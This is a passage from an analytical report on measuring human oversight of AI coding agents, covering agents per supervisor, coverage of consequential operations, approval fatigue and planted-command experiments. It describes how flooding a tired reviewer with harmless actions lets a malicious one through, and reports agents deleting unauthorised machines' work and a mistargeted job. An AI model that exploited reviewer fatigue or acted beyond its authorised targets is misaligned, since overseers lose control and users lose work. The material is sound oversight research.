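A person can only accumulate 60 hours of agent turns in a day by running several agents at once. Johnston and colleagues estimate that on an average day in June 2026, OpenAI employees at the 99th percentile ran about 71 hours of turns, equivalent to roughly three agents working around the clock. To review all of that in a ten-hour workday, a person would have to cover about seven hours of agent work every hour. The median employee ran 2.5 hours of turns.

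In one week of June, 28.6 percent of Codex users at OpenAI had five or more agents working simultaneously at some point, and only 10.7 percent never ran more than one at a time. Parallel use was much less common outside the company, where about two-thirds of users never ran more than one agent at a time. These figures are peaks, and an overlap of just over 30 seconds was enough to count, so they don't measure how many agents people usually supervised.

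When a workflow has several agents, an analyst has to calculate the gaps between checkpoints separately for each one. Suppose a person checks one of five agents every 10 minutes, in rotation. A combined log shows a checkpoint every 10 minutes, but each agent works for 50 minutes between checks.

Researchers in human-robot interaction have studied how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start with a curve that shows how a robot's effectiveness falls after its user stops paying attention. They define neglect time as how long the robot can go without attention before its effectiveness drops below a minimum acceptable level. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, define interaction time as the expected time a person must then spend to bring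 the robot back to peak performance.

Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can manage:

fan-out = (neglect time ÷ interaction time) + 1

Suppose an agent can work for 30 minutes before it needs a check, and each check takes 10 minutes. The fan-out is 30 ÷ 10 + 1, or 4. The person checks agent A for the first 10 minutes, then B, C and D for 10 minutes each. The person returns to A at minute 40, just as its 30 minutes run out. A fifth agent would make the person 10 minutes late for every check.

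The formula assumes identical robots. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues require each robot's neglect time to be long enough for the person to attend to the others. If agent D could safely work unattended for only 15 minutes, this team would not be feasible, because checking A, B and C takes 30 minutes.

Even this is an upper limit, because people do not always notice at once that a machine needs them. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add waiting time to the formula:

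fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If each agent in the example waited an average of 5 minutes for attention, the fan-out would fall from 4 to 3. Cummings and Mitchell tested their version with 12 people, who each supervised four simulated military aircraft. Aircraft waited an average of 264 seconds when the operator had not noticed a problem, and 35 seconds when they were queuing behind another aircraft. Including these delays lowered the predicted capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. The smallest reduction was for software that acted on its own unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds. Only three people used each version of the software, so these percentages are rough.

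### What changes for software agents

The robot research also helps explain what goes wrong when an agent speeds up. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood varied the speed of simulated robots searching a maze but kept their intelligence and controls the same. When the simplest robots moved three times as fast, they reached obstacles sooner, and fan-out fell from 2.54 to 0.89. A value below 1 means the person could not keep even one robot moving all the time.

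Working faster therefore shortens both the gap between checkpoints and the time a person can safely look away (the neglect time). Suppose the single agent in the example run needed a check after every 100 tool calls, or 50 minutes. Its longest gap was then three times its neglect time. Five subagents together make 100 calls in 10 minutes, so their 30-minute gap is also three times their neglect time. Dividing the gap by neglect time removes the apparent improvement from working faster.

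Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed robots at random in a maze and timed how long they made progress alone. This overestimated how long users left them alone, because people saw dead ends coming or did not trust the robots to get around small obstacles. Olsen and Wood then switched to activity time, which runs from a user's command until the robot stops making progress or receives another command. A turn in Claude Code is closer to activity time than to neglect time. The user may be watching the machine closely during either a turn or a period of activity time, and a distrustful user can shorten both even if the machine has not changed.

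Olsen and Wood could also see when a robot was stuck, because it stopped moving. A software agent that has misunderstood its task may keep editing files and passing tests, so the user has no sign that its neglect time has run out. Olsen and Goodrich describe a milder version of this problem, in which a robot approaches its target quickly while heading into a dead end.

The formula also assumes that robots work independently and that attention restores their performance. Five subagents migrating one database are not independent, since an error by one can ruin the others' work. If one of them deletes a table that has no backup, human attention cannot restore it.

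Interaction time may not stay fixed either. A robot's operator mostly needs to know where the robot is now, but someone reviewing an agent may have to examine everything it has done since the last check. If every 10 minutes of agent work takes 5 minutes to review, the review takes 15 minutes after 30 minutes of work and an hour after two hours. The ratio of work time to review time is 2 in both cases, so the fan-out is 3 however long the agent can work alone. A more reliable agent would then let the person check less often but not supervise more agents, unless the review became faster or the person left some of the work unread.

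## Counting consequential operations that pass a person first

When a person supervises more agents than they can review, it matters which work they read. Most tool calls could go wrong without lasting harm. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in its API sample were irreversible, and gives an email to a customer as an example. Zhu and Cai point out that even someone who approves every call may miss the one consequential call among hundreds. An alternative is to count only the consequential operations and ask how many of them a person approved first.

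*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) also makes a legal argument for approval in advance. It lists emails to third parties, financial transactions, changes to production databases and deployments to live systems as irreversible actions. It concludes that review afterward is not enough when such an action would leave an unacceptable risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It recommends that the software continue any work that does not depend on the held action, so that waiting for a person does not stop the whole run.

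Irreversible actions are rare among tool calls, but many runs may include at least one. If every call had an independent 0.8 percent chance of being irreversible, 96 percent of 400-call runs would include an irreversible action. Such actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so the true share is likely lower. Anthropic's data don't show the share because the company judged each call in isolation. The 0.8 percent is also an estimate by a Claude model, which had no information about whether an action affected a real system or a test. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents often edit files repeatedly and version control can undo most edits.

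In the example run, 12 of 400 calls (3 percent) are consequential. The share is higher partly because the job is a live migration and partly because "consequential" also includes reversible effects outside the workspace.

### What makes an operation consequential

An operation is consequential if it is irreversible or reaches beyond the workspace. Severity and authorization affect how much it matters that nobody checked an operation, but not whether it counts as consequential.

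*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) grades actions by reversibility in five classes: no effect, fully restorable, compensable at a known and limited cost, hard to recover from, and irreversible. An action counts as fully restorable when someone recorded the earlier state, the agent already has the authority to restore it, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change.

A reversible action can also become irreversible later. Waghmare and Sufi restored saved copies of four test files that an agent had edited, and recovered the original each time. But when a colleague had edited another paragraph in the meantime, restoring the copy erased the colleague's work in all four files. *POLAR* (2026), a system for screening agents' tool calls, has a separate category for actions that are reversible only while some condition holds.

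Reach and reversibility can rank the same actions differently. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) ranks harmful actions on a seven-level scale. An irreversible action that affects only the user is at level 3, an effect on another party is at level 4, and giving someone new access is at level 5. An unwanted calendar invitation to an outsider therefore ranks above the permanent loss of the user's only copy of a file, though many users would consider the loss worse.

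Severity is the amount of harm an operation could do. It can be high even when a remedy exists, since a customer may suffer a real loss before anyone refunds a mistaken payment.

An operation is authorized if the user agreed to that particular operation. In the system card for its GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI describes a case in which a user authorized an agent to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. The agent could not find them, so it deleted work on machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, and later acknowledged that some of that work might be lost. The user had authorized the kind of action but not the target. Authorization affects whether the agent needs to ask the user again, but an authorized deletion is still consequential and belongs in the count.

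### Published scales and tiers

Anthropic has published several ways of sorting agents' actions, including the irreversible label and a risk score from its usage study. Its announcement of the new default also describes a harm scale, which the company used to compare auto mode with manual approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the tiers that determine which actions auto mode reviews. Amazon Web Services (AWS) recommends its own three tiers in *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*.

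| Scheme | How it sorts actions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's irreversible label | Irreversible or not | Describing API traffic |
| Anthropic's risk score | From 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (could cause substantial harm) | Comparing groups of similar calls |
| Anthropic's harm severity scale | 0: reversible and confined to the workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. 7: production-level harm, such as deleting rows from a production database. 10: irreversible and company-wide, such as leaking all the source code | Grading flagged sessions afterward |
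| Auto mode's tiers | Tools that cannot change anything, or that the user has allowed; file edits inside the project; everything else | Choosing which actions a classifier reviews |
| AWS's tiers | Autonomous: low-risk and reversible. Notify: medium-risk. Approve: high-risk or irreversible | Choosing which actions a person must approve |

The two numerical scales are not interchangeable. Anthropic treats its risk scores as useful for comparing actions, not as precise measurements, and publishes averages for groups of similar calls. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4, deploying fixes to live web applications 3.6, and trading cryptocurrency autonomously 2.2. The medical requests ranked highest although they only read and display data, while a completed trade usually can't be undone. A measure based on reversibility would tend to rank trading highest and record retrieval lowest.

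Anthropic paired the harm severity scale with a scale for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. It used the two together to separate harm the user directly requested from harm the agent caused on its own initiative.

Auto mode's third tier covers much more than consequential operations. It includes web fetches, shell commands and subagent creation, most of which are harmless. Edits inside the project skip the classifier because people can review them through version control, but that reasoning does not apply to project files that Git ignores.

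AWS's "notify" tier creates a human checkpoint only if the person notified can still stop or undo the action. AWS's guidance also differs on which operations need approval. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* requires a reviewer's approval even for low-risk writes, whereas under the three tiers an agent could make those writes alone if they were reversible.

Some authors list types of action instead of grading them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) requires renewed approval for external messages, permission changes, payments, deletions and deployments. Such a list is easy to apply, but it puts deleting a scratch file in the same category as deleting a production table. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) would also send an action to a person if it is novel or the system has low confidence in it. Novelty and confidence depend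 on the circumstances, so the same command might need approval the first time and not the tenth.

A broad definition of a consequential operation can include much more of what agents do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 publicly available tools for agents and estimated their use from downloads. Tools that directly change something outside the model rose from 27 percent of use in November 2024 to 65 percent in February 2026. This is consistent with the 0.8 percent figure, because most changes are reversible and downloads do not measure how often agents call a tool. Stein rated stakes by how consequential decisions are in the occupation that a tool supports. This method is practical for so many tools, but it cannot distinguish a tool's harmless uses from its dangerous ones.

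Waghmare and Sufi compared definitions by applying different approval rules to the same 1,209 recorded runs, which contained 8,761 tool calls and no planted malicious instructions. A rule limited to high-severity actions would have required approval for 1,087 calls (12 percent). A rule covering everything that writes data would have required it for 1,895 (22 percent), and their own rule, which also depends on what the agent has already read, for 1,904. Nobody answered these hypothetical requests, so the comparison measures how much reviewing each rule would require but not what reviewers would have caught.

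### Operations per checkpoint and coverage

With the consequential operations identified, an analyst can calculate:

consequential operations per checkpoint = consequential operations ÷ human checkpoints

coverage = consequential operations approved beforehand ÷ all consequential operations

In the example run, a person approved 2 of the 12 consequential operations before they ran, so coverage is 2 ÷ 12, or 17 percent. The run had 23 checkpoints, so consequential operations per checkpoint is 12 ÷ 23, or 0.52. That is almost two checkpoints for every consequential operation, which looks like dense supervision despite the low coverage.

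The measures give different results because operations per checkpoint compares two totals without matching operations to checkpoints. Twenty-one of the 23 checkpoints came in the first 65 minutes, when only two consequential operations ran. Coverage counts the operations that a person had to approve first.

Coverage depends on what counts as approving an operation. If the plan the user approved at minute 5 mentioned all twelve operations, counting that approval would raise coverage to 100 percent. But a plan does not show the commands themselves, so the 17 percent figure includes only operations the user specifically approved. Even then, coverage does not show whether the user read the request.

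Refusals also complicate the calculation, because an operation that a person refuses never runs and so isn't counted. Suppose the request the user refused had been for a thirteenth consequential operation. Counting only the operations that ran would still give 2 ÷ 12, even though the gate had prevented a potentially serious mistake. Counting every consequential operation the agent attempted would give 3 ÷ 13, or 23 percent.

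### Removing the routine prompts

Suppose the user had saved an allow-rule for routine commands before starting. Eighteen of the 20 permission prompts would disappear, leaving the two for consequential operations. The table compares this variant with one in which the user also has to approve each of the other ten consequential operations.

| | Original run | Allow-rule | Allow-rule and ten more gates |
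|---|---|---|---|
| Human checkpoints | 23 | 5 | 15 |
| Tool calls per checkpoint | 17.4 | 80 | 26.7 |
| Consequential operations per checkpoint | 0.52 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| Coverage | 17% | 17% | 100% |

The allow-rule raises tool calls per checkpoint from 17.4 to 80, but coverage stays at 17 percent because the same two operations still need approval. With the ten extra gates, the user answers fewer requests than in the original run and approves every consequential operation. Yet that arrangement would rank below the original on both ratios.

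The allow-rule has a drawback that coverage doesn't measure. The user approved both consequential operations, so the command they refused must have been one of the 18 routine ones, which the rule would have allowed to run. A routine command can still be a mistake, and correcting it early may prevent an hour of wasted work.

The result also depends on how narrow the rule is. If the user had allowed every Python command, as many Claude Code users do, and the agent had performed both operations with Python scripts, the last two prompts would also have disappeared and coverage would have been zero. AWS notes that a permission rule moves human judgment from when the agent acts to when someone grants the permission. It recommends limiting each rule to a specific command, form of input or resource, and excluding higher-risk operations or asking for confirmation again at intervals.

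### Weighting operations by severity

Coverage treats all consequential operations as equal. A severity-weighted measure adds up how much an agent has done since anyone last looked:

exposure = total severity of unapproved operations since the last checkpoint

This version leaves out operations that a person approved in advance. Suppose the twelve operations had the following scores on Anthropic's harm severity scale.

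| When they ran | Approved first? | Severity scores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes 8 to 65 | Yes | 9, 3 | 12 |
| Minutes 65 to 90 | No | 3 | 3 |
| Minutes 90 to 240 | No | 7, 7 and seven 3s | 35 |

Exposure is zero until minute 65 and reaches 3 before the user interrupts. It then returns to zero and climbs to 35 by the diff review. Unlike coverage, exposure could be calculated during the run and used to trigger a checkpoint, for example whenever it passed 10. Coverage can also account for severity. The approved operations have 12 of the 50 points, so severity-weighted coverage is 24 percent.

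Adding the scores assumes that seven operations scored 3 are as bad as three scored 7. The published anchors describe harm at 0, 7 and 10, but they do not establish that equivalence. They therefore do not support the conclusion that the seven lesser operations in the last stretch, which total 21 points, matter more than the two serious ones, which total 14.

Other weights would change the answer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) assigns a penalty of 1 to interrupting someone over a safe action, 5 to letting an action run when it needed approval, and 50 to letting one run when it should have been blocked. If the two serious operations each counted 50 and the others 5, the serious ones would make up 74 percent of the last stretch's exposure instead of 40 percent. Turan chose these penalties rather than deriving them from losses. With them, the policy with the lowest penalty for the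 system tested was to send almost everything to a person, and Turan acknowledges that a less extreme ratio would give a different result.

Instead of adding scores, one can use only the worst one. Owiredu-Ashley grades a run by its most serious action, with a separate top level for harmful actions that escalate. The peak score in the last stretch would be 7 whether the agent deleted rows from one production database or twenty. *POLAR* calculates a cumulative loss for a sequence and combines it with a hard gate, so its decision does not depend only on the total.

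Exposure also resets to zero at each checkpoint, even if the checkpoint doesn't deal with everything before it. The diff review at minute 240 clears the total, although rejecting the diff would not restore a deleted table. A stricter version would remove an operation's points only when someone had checked its effects. None of these versions accounts for the chance of error, so a dangerous command that the agent has run correctly a thousand times gets the same weight as one it has never tried.

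### The same command with different effects

An analyst cannot always grade an operation from its command alone. Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the risk of `python script.py` depends on the file, so Cursor's classifier can read the file before deciding. Anthropic notes that uploading code with `git push` may be routine if it goes to the team's private repository and a leak if it goes to a public one, so auto mode's classifier checks the destination.

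Whether an action can be reversed also depends on the surrounding software. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs that contained unsaved text and reopened them. In their tests, Chromium and Firefox recovered text from an ordinary text box, while Safari did not. None of the three recovered text from an editor with formatting. Closing a tab therefore has no single reversibility class, and a log would have to record the browser and the type of editor for the action to be graded correctly.

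Sometimes the agent chooses the wrong target. In an incident that Anthropic describes, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked for jobs on the company's computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the closest name, which could have belonged to someone else. Deleting the user's own job would have been an ordinary request, and the command would have differed only in an identifier that a reviewer might not recognize.

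### Small steps and large effects

Operations can be harmless separately but serious in combination. It may be reasonable to delete an old backup while the live table exists, or to delete the table while the backup exists, but once an agent has done both, nobody can recover the data. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, makes the general point that an outcome can be wrong even though every step was permitted.

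AI graders can miss such combinations. Owiredu-Ashley had three models apply the seven-level scale to 188 recorded runs, and their ratings matched a rule-based grader's on 86 to 97 percent of them. But all three rated every escalating chain of actions at level 4 instead of the top level, because they rated the worst single action without accounting for a later step that made it worse. The sample contained only a handful of these chains, too few to show how common the problem is.

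Grouping operations also affects the count. If the agent had performed its last nine consequential operations with one migration script, an analyst who counted tool calls would find four consequential operations instead of twelve. Coverage would rise from 17 to 50 percent, even though the user had approved nothing more. Auto mode's classifier treats a chain of commands as one action when deciding whether to block it. That makes sense for a decision about the whole chain, but a coverage figure should count the effects separately where the records allow.

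### Errors and disagreements in the labels

Millions of tool calls are too many to label by hand, so a model often labels them. In tests of auto mode, Anthropic's classifier blocked 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17 percent of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

A low rate of false alarms can still produce many wrong labels when the target is rare. Suppose a model with the same error rates labeled 10,000 calls, of which 80 were consequential. It would find about 66 of them, miss 14 and wrongly label 40 other calls as consequential, so more than a third of its positive labels would be wrong. The missed operations would be left out of the coverage calculation. If a model overlooked four of the ten unapproved operations in the example run and made no other errors,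 measured coverage would be 25 percent. These figures are only illustrative, because Anthropic's classifier decides what to block, not what is consequential.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR" (pull request, a proposed set of code changes) has not necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history. These misses suggest that a model may grade severity more reliably than authorization, which depends on what the user meant.

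Reviewers can also disagree because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Turan had a model label 125 agent actions in three reviewer roles. It labeled 87 actions safe in the pragmatic role but only 45 in the cautious one, so the number needing attention was 38 or 80, depending on the role. Agreement across the three roles was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52. Some of the disagreement came from the roles themselves, and Turan deliberately chose many difficult cases, so human reviewers might agree more often on ordinary work.

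Toolmakers' labels are not a simple way to identify consequential operations. Many tools for agents come with hints about whether they only read data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi compared these hints with their own draft classes for 481 tools and found that the two disagreed for 118. For 61 tools, the choice of label determined whether an agent would need approval. But the draft classes are not a reliable standard either. One author reviewed 148 of them with AI assistance, leaving only 75 unchanged and raising most of the others.

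### Who sets the threshold

Even with perfect labels, whoever decides what is serious enough to count can change the coverage. With the severity scores above, the same run gives three results:

| Lowest severity counted | Operations counted | Approved first | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 2 | 17% |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 9 | 1 | 1 | 100% |

A company that wanted a good score could choose 9 and report that a person had approved every critical operation. The statement would be true, although nobody had approved two operations as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

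OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) shows how a published score can depend on which actions are counted. In tests, the agent asked for confirmation before 91.0 percent of relevant actions. Among the actions OpenAI considered critical, it asked before all permission changes and financial transactions and before 99.9 percent of high-stakes communications. OpenAI says flaws in the test made the 91.0 percent figure too low, so part of the difference may not be real. These rates also measure how often the model stopped on its own, whereas coverage in the strict sense requires a gate that the model cannot skip.

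Changing the policy can also invalidate comparisons over time. Gomes and McPeak report that when Cursor revised its classifier's categories, it had to relabel or rebuild its test data. They also found cases that the classifier allowed six times and blocked four times, which usually meant that the policy or the prompt was not specific enough. A company that reports rising coverage after revising its categories should recalculate the earlier figure with the new ones.

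*R-BED* requires evaluators to declare a reversibility class for each action and the class at which actions need human approval. If a company fixes that threshold before the run, it cannot change it after seeing which operations went unapproved. Publishing coverage at several thresholds would also let readers who disagree with the company's choice use a different one.

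## Testing whether people attend to the checkpoints

The example run would have 23 human checkpoints and 17 percent coverage whether the user answered every permission prompt without reading it or spent a minute studying each command.

Telling these users apart requires a catch rate, which is the share of harmful actions a reviewer stops out of those they are shown. Ordinary logs rarely provide one, because nobody labels the harmful requests in advance and many are never discovered. Researchers can instead plant harmful requests and record whether the reviewer approves them.

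### The planted-command experiment

Anthropic reported a large test of this kind in August 2026. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

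Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The classifier that reviews actions in auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89 percent). With this many testers, the sampling error on their refusal rate is about 2 percentage points either way.

People also did worse in longer sessions. They refused about 17 percent of the planted commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with people tiring of answering prompts, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked through quickly may have been more likely to reach a 50th prompt, which would explain part of the drop.

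Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that people approved and allowed 6 that people refused. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| **Total** | **143** | **910** | **1,053** |

Adding human review to the classifier would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. People caught 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed and 15 percent of those it blocked, so their mistakes overlapped with the classifier's, perhaps because some commands looked less dangerous to both. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that independence between reviewers has to be measured for each pair.

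The experiment has several limitations. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, not on their own code. They had little to lose from a bad command, which could have made them less careful, though knowing that someone was evaluating them could have had the opposite effect. It is also unclear how experienced they were, because Anthropic's article calls them "professional testers" while the caption of Anthropic's chart calls them "paid developers".

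Each person saw only one planted command, so we can't tell from the results whether a few people read nearly everything or everyone reads occasionally. An individual user's catch rate could be far from 13.6 percent. Anthropic also does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which matters because someone who refuses every command has a perfect catch rate.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and it compared the classifier with people clicking through prompts rather than with experts who had time to investigate. In its March 2026 account of auto mode, Anthropic acknowledged that switching to it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The gap between 13.6 and 89 percent is too large for modest biases to explain, but the 13.6 percent figure may not apply to other users, commands or interfaces.

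### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. From May to June 2026, it examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, using only accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded the harm in each session. Among flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained production-level or worse harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. The gap appeared at every severity level Anthropic tested.

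These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on what the pipeline flags. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions with serious unrequested harm, say 24. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 auto mode sessions and 381 manual ones, the shares would still be 2.4 and 6.3 percent. The pipeline could flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, it often flagged ones in which the classifier had already prevented the harm.

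Users also chose their own modes. People who work on production systems may prefer manual approval, and their sessions offer more opportunities for serious harm. The comparison benefits from using real work, but it does not establish that manual approval caused the difference.

### Approval rates

Companies can calculate approval rates without planting anything. Anthropic reported in March that Claude Code users accepted 93 percent of permission prompts. By August the figure was 97 percent, which the company took as a sign that many users approve prompts reflexively. It also acknowledged that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

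A 97 percent approval rate is consistent with either perfect review or no review. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 of them should be refused. A reviewer who refuses exactly those 30 has the same approval rate as one who refuses 3 percent of requests at random.

| | Perfect reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved | 970 (97%) | 970 (97%) |
| Bad requests refused | 30 of 30 | About 1 of 30 |
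| Good requests refused | 0 | About 29 |
| Catch rate | 100% | 3% |

An approval rate is more informative if the share of bad requests is known, because it then puts a limit on the catch rate:

highest possible catch rate = share of requests refused ÷ share of requests that deserve refusal

If 10 percent of requests deserved refusal, a reviewer who refused 3 percent could catch at most 30 percent of the bad ones. If only 0.5 percent did, the same reviewer could have caught them all, but at least five out of six refusals would have been unnecessary.

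The rise from 93 to 97 percent does not prove that people became less careful. Agents may have made fewer bad requests by August, or cautious users may have moved to other modes. The two reports also don't give enough detail to confirm that Anthropic calculated both figures the same way.

Users rejected 39 percent of plans, 13 times the rate for individual permission requests. Anthropic infers that they examine plans more closely. That is plausible, since an agent typically presents few plans and each involves decisions the user cares about. But plans may also deserve rejection more often, because a plan gives the user more to disagree with than a single command does, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for a revision. To compare attention directly, researchers would have to plant flaws in both plans and commands.

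### Fatigue and habit

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention as a person answers many similar requests. It can also lead people to turn the requests off. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of file damage and judged that problems with user review contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80 reports, the agent had acted with automatic approval, which the researchers attribute to the burden of answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Turning off the requests removes the checkpoints, so fatigue can reduce realized density as well as the catch rate.

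People approve repeatedly for reasons other than fatigue. Salerno and colleagues suggest that they may do so out of habit or pressure to deliver work, rather than because they increasingly trust the agent. The reason matters because fewer approval prompts might help a tired reviewer but would do little for someone with three hours to finish a job.

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) looked for similar changes in code review. They studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least 10 pull requests from coding agents on GitHub, for a total of 11,429 reviews over seven months. The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late period. Approvals rose from 30.1 to 36.8 percent of reviews, and requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent. Most of the other reviews were comments without a verdict.

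Reviewers also wrote fewer comments on specific lines of code, averaging 1.01 across their first tenth of reviews and 0.79 across their last tenth, a 22 percent decline. Those whose approval rates rose the most tended to have the largest drops in commenting. Yu and colleagues conclude that habituation is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who had simply learned to trust the agents would have kept inspecting the code as closely.

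That argument is weak, because better code also needs fewer comments. The researchers did not measure code quality directly, and they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. Two of their other findings suggest that improvement is not the whole explanation. Approval was more closely related to a reviewer's own experience than to the calendar date, and it rose for several different agents. But experienced reviewers may also have learned to give agents suitable tasks, which would improve the code they received.

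The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. This measure includes time in the queue, so the increase does not mean that people spent longer reading. The researchers suspect that growing backlogs caused the increase.

### When more review makes oversight worse

If every request uses up some attention, adding checkpoints could let more dangerous actions through. Turan explored this possibility with a simulated reviewer whose reliability depends on the number of requests already handled:

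reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

Reliability here is the probability that the reviewer stops a dangerous action. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The probability falls to one half by the 50th request and stays at one in five from the 65th onward.

Turan applied this model to 125 agent actions, 83 of which needed approval or blocking. An AI model or a fixed rule gave each action a risk score, and actions above a chosen threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Dangerous actions could get through if their scores were too low or the reviewer was tired. Turan then varied the threshold to find the share of actions that a person should review.

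| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Even when tired, this reviewer catches 20 percent of dangerous actions, so reviewing any particular dangerous action is better than not reviewing it. Reviewing everything does worse overall because the extra requests tire the reviewer before later dangerous actions arrive.

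An attacker could exploit this by surrounding one malicious action with many harmless ones. Turan simulated a reviewer with a capacity of 25 under two policies. When 88 percent of routine actions went to the reviewer, 50 harmless actions gave the attacker a 40 percent chance of success. When only 26 percent went to the reviewer, the attack failed until there were about 100 harmless actions. Sending fewer actions to the reviewer only delayed the problem, because the attacker's success rate eventually reached about 80 percent under both policies.

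Turan assumed the fatigue in these results, choosing the capacity, the rate of decline and the minimum reliability without testing any people. The simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh, and the formula does not let rest restore attention. Turan says the best share is below 100 percent because the model assumes a reviewer who tires, and presents the work as a reason to run a human study.

Anthropic's testers became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as sessions went on, as the model predicts, but they started at 17 percent rather than 100. Suppose 10 of 100 requests are dangerous, spread evenly, and a reviewer catches 17 percent of the dangerous ones in the first 50 requests and 5 percent in the next 50. Reviewing all 100 would catch an average of 1.1 dangerous actions. Reviewing just the 50 that look riskiest would catch more only if they included at least seven of the ten dangerous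 ones. So cutting prompts helps only if the method for choosing which to keep is good at finding dangerous actions. In this example, most of the dangerous actions would get through either way.

### Fewer prompts and user-written rules

Two ways to reduce prompts are to have a model handle the safe actions and to let users write rules in advance. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) compared both methods with per-action approval. The August experiment included 113 people without professional software backgrounds. Each supervised a simulated assistant through the same 18 actions, such as handling email and arranging a trip to the airport. Eleven actions were necessary for the assigned tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks, which the study counted as overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a $25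 lounge pass.

People in the first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions and sent the other ten, including all seven cases of overreach, to the user. People in the third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information.

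| | Approve every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on decisions and rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Overreach approved when shown to the user | 40% | 46% | 67% |
| All overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |

User-written rules gave the weakest protection. After adjustment, they blocked 20 percentage points less overreach than per-action approval (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They also blocked about 15 points less than automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

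The rules did little because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, which postponed those decisions until the assistant acted. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 had run automatically under an "allow" rule. Yan could not determine why this group approved more of what it saw. The prompts included only actions that participants had chosen to review, so the approval rates are not directly comparable between groups. The total share of actions blocked avoids this problem because it includes those stopped by a "never" rule.

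Automated review removed eight prompts about acceptable actions and kept every prompt about overreach. People who saw this shorter set did not refuse a larger share of the overreach than people who saw all 18 actions, so removing routine prompts did not improve attention in this short session. This does not contradict the decline after 50 prompts in Anthropic's experiment, because nobody here saw more than 18.

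An approval did not always mean inattention. Across the three groups, 90 percent of people who were asked let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, and many may have wanted the help. Under their own rules, 23 people saw a request for access to bank transactions and 15 approved it, which is harder to explain this way. No real money or private data was involved, which may have made people more permissive.

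Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, including those with the weakest protection. Asking users whether they feel in control is therefore a poor test of whether their checkpoints work.

### Careful checks that miss the fault

The planted commands in Anthropic's experiment were clearly dangerous. Other faults are hard to see, and a person can miss them even after spending time looking. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Looks Fine to Me* with 36 people who each used a coding agent on six short Python tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied tests but contained a defect. The instructions warned participants that these tests covered only basic functionality.

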